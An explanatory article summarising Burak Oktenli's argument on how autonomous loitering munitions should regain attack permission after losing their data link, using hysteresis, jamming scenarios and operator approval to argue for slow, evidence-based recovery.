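Rules for a lost link also have to cover what happens when the link returns. Writing for the Modern War Institute in August 2026, independent researcher Burak Oktenli imagines a loitering munition that loses its data link and reliable navigation, and correctly restricts itself. Then it receives a clean position update, or the link briefly returns. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition immediately regains full permission to attack, even though an enemy may have arranged the improvement.

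When conditions stay near the threshold, the weapon may switch back and forth between permissions, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Heating systems avoid a similar problem by leaving a gap between the on and off temperatures, which engineers call hysteresis. A heater that turns on below 19 degrees and off above 21 doesn't keep switching around 20. Oktenli's equivalent rule for weapons, "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately," removes permissions as soon as conditions worsen and restores them more carefully.

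Under one proposal, designers would specify the conditions required for each kind of action a weapon may take, from navigating to firing. If a condition fails, the weapon would immediately lose permission for that action. To regain it, the weapon would need sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination. The restored permission should hold only for the target track, navigation fix and software version that justified it.

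Testers should then attack the recovery process and record what the weapon is allowed to do from moment to moment. According to Oktenli, a Pentagon manual already calls for testing autonomous systems under electronic attack and in degraded states, but this record is not yet an explicit, standard part of those tests.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a jammer transmits for eight seconds and pauses for two. If the software restores permission after one second of uninterrupted signal, the weapon may attack during one second in every ten, at moments the enemy picks. If the software waits for five seconds, the weapon never regains permission. But a five-second rule can fail on real links. Before the Predator crash of March 2016, both links came back for five to seven seconds and then dropped again. Time alone is therefore a poor test, which is a reason to ask the operator as well.

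Restoring permission slowly can also help an enemy. Oktenli argues against restoring it quickly because intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. But under a five-second rule, an enemy needs only a short pulse every four seconds to keep a weapon restricted for its whole flight. An operator could send approval in a shorter gap, but would first need to see a recent picture, and video takes far more bandwidth than an order.

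Oktenli answers the objection that any such rule lets an enemy create a sanctuary by jamming. He argues that full permission under bad evidence does not defeat the jammer and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have commanders decide in advance what a jammed weapon may still do, such as navigate, keep track of a target, relay data or return to a set area. They might also let it attack certain classes of target that several independent onboard sensors confirm. Allowing such attacks would shrink the sanctuary, but if nobody had selected the target, the weapon would be choosing a new one, with the same risks of misidentification and repeated error.

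He does not propose one recovery rule for every weapon. A short-range defense against many incoming missiles may need its permission restored within moments, while a loitering munition near civilians can wait for its operator.
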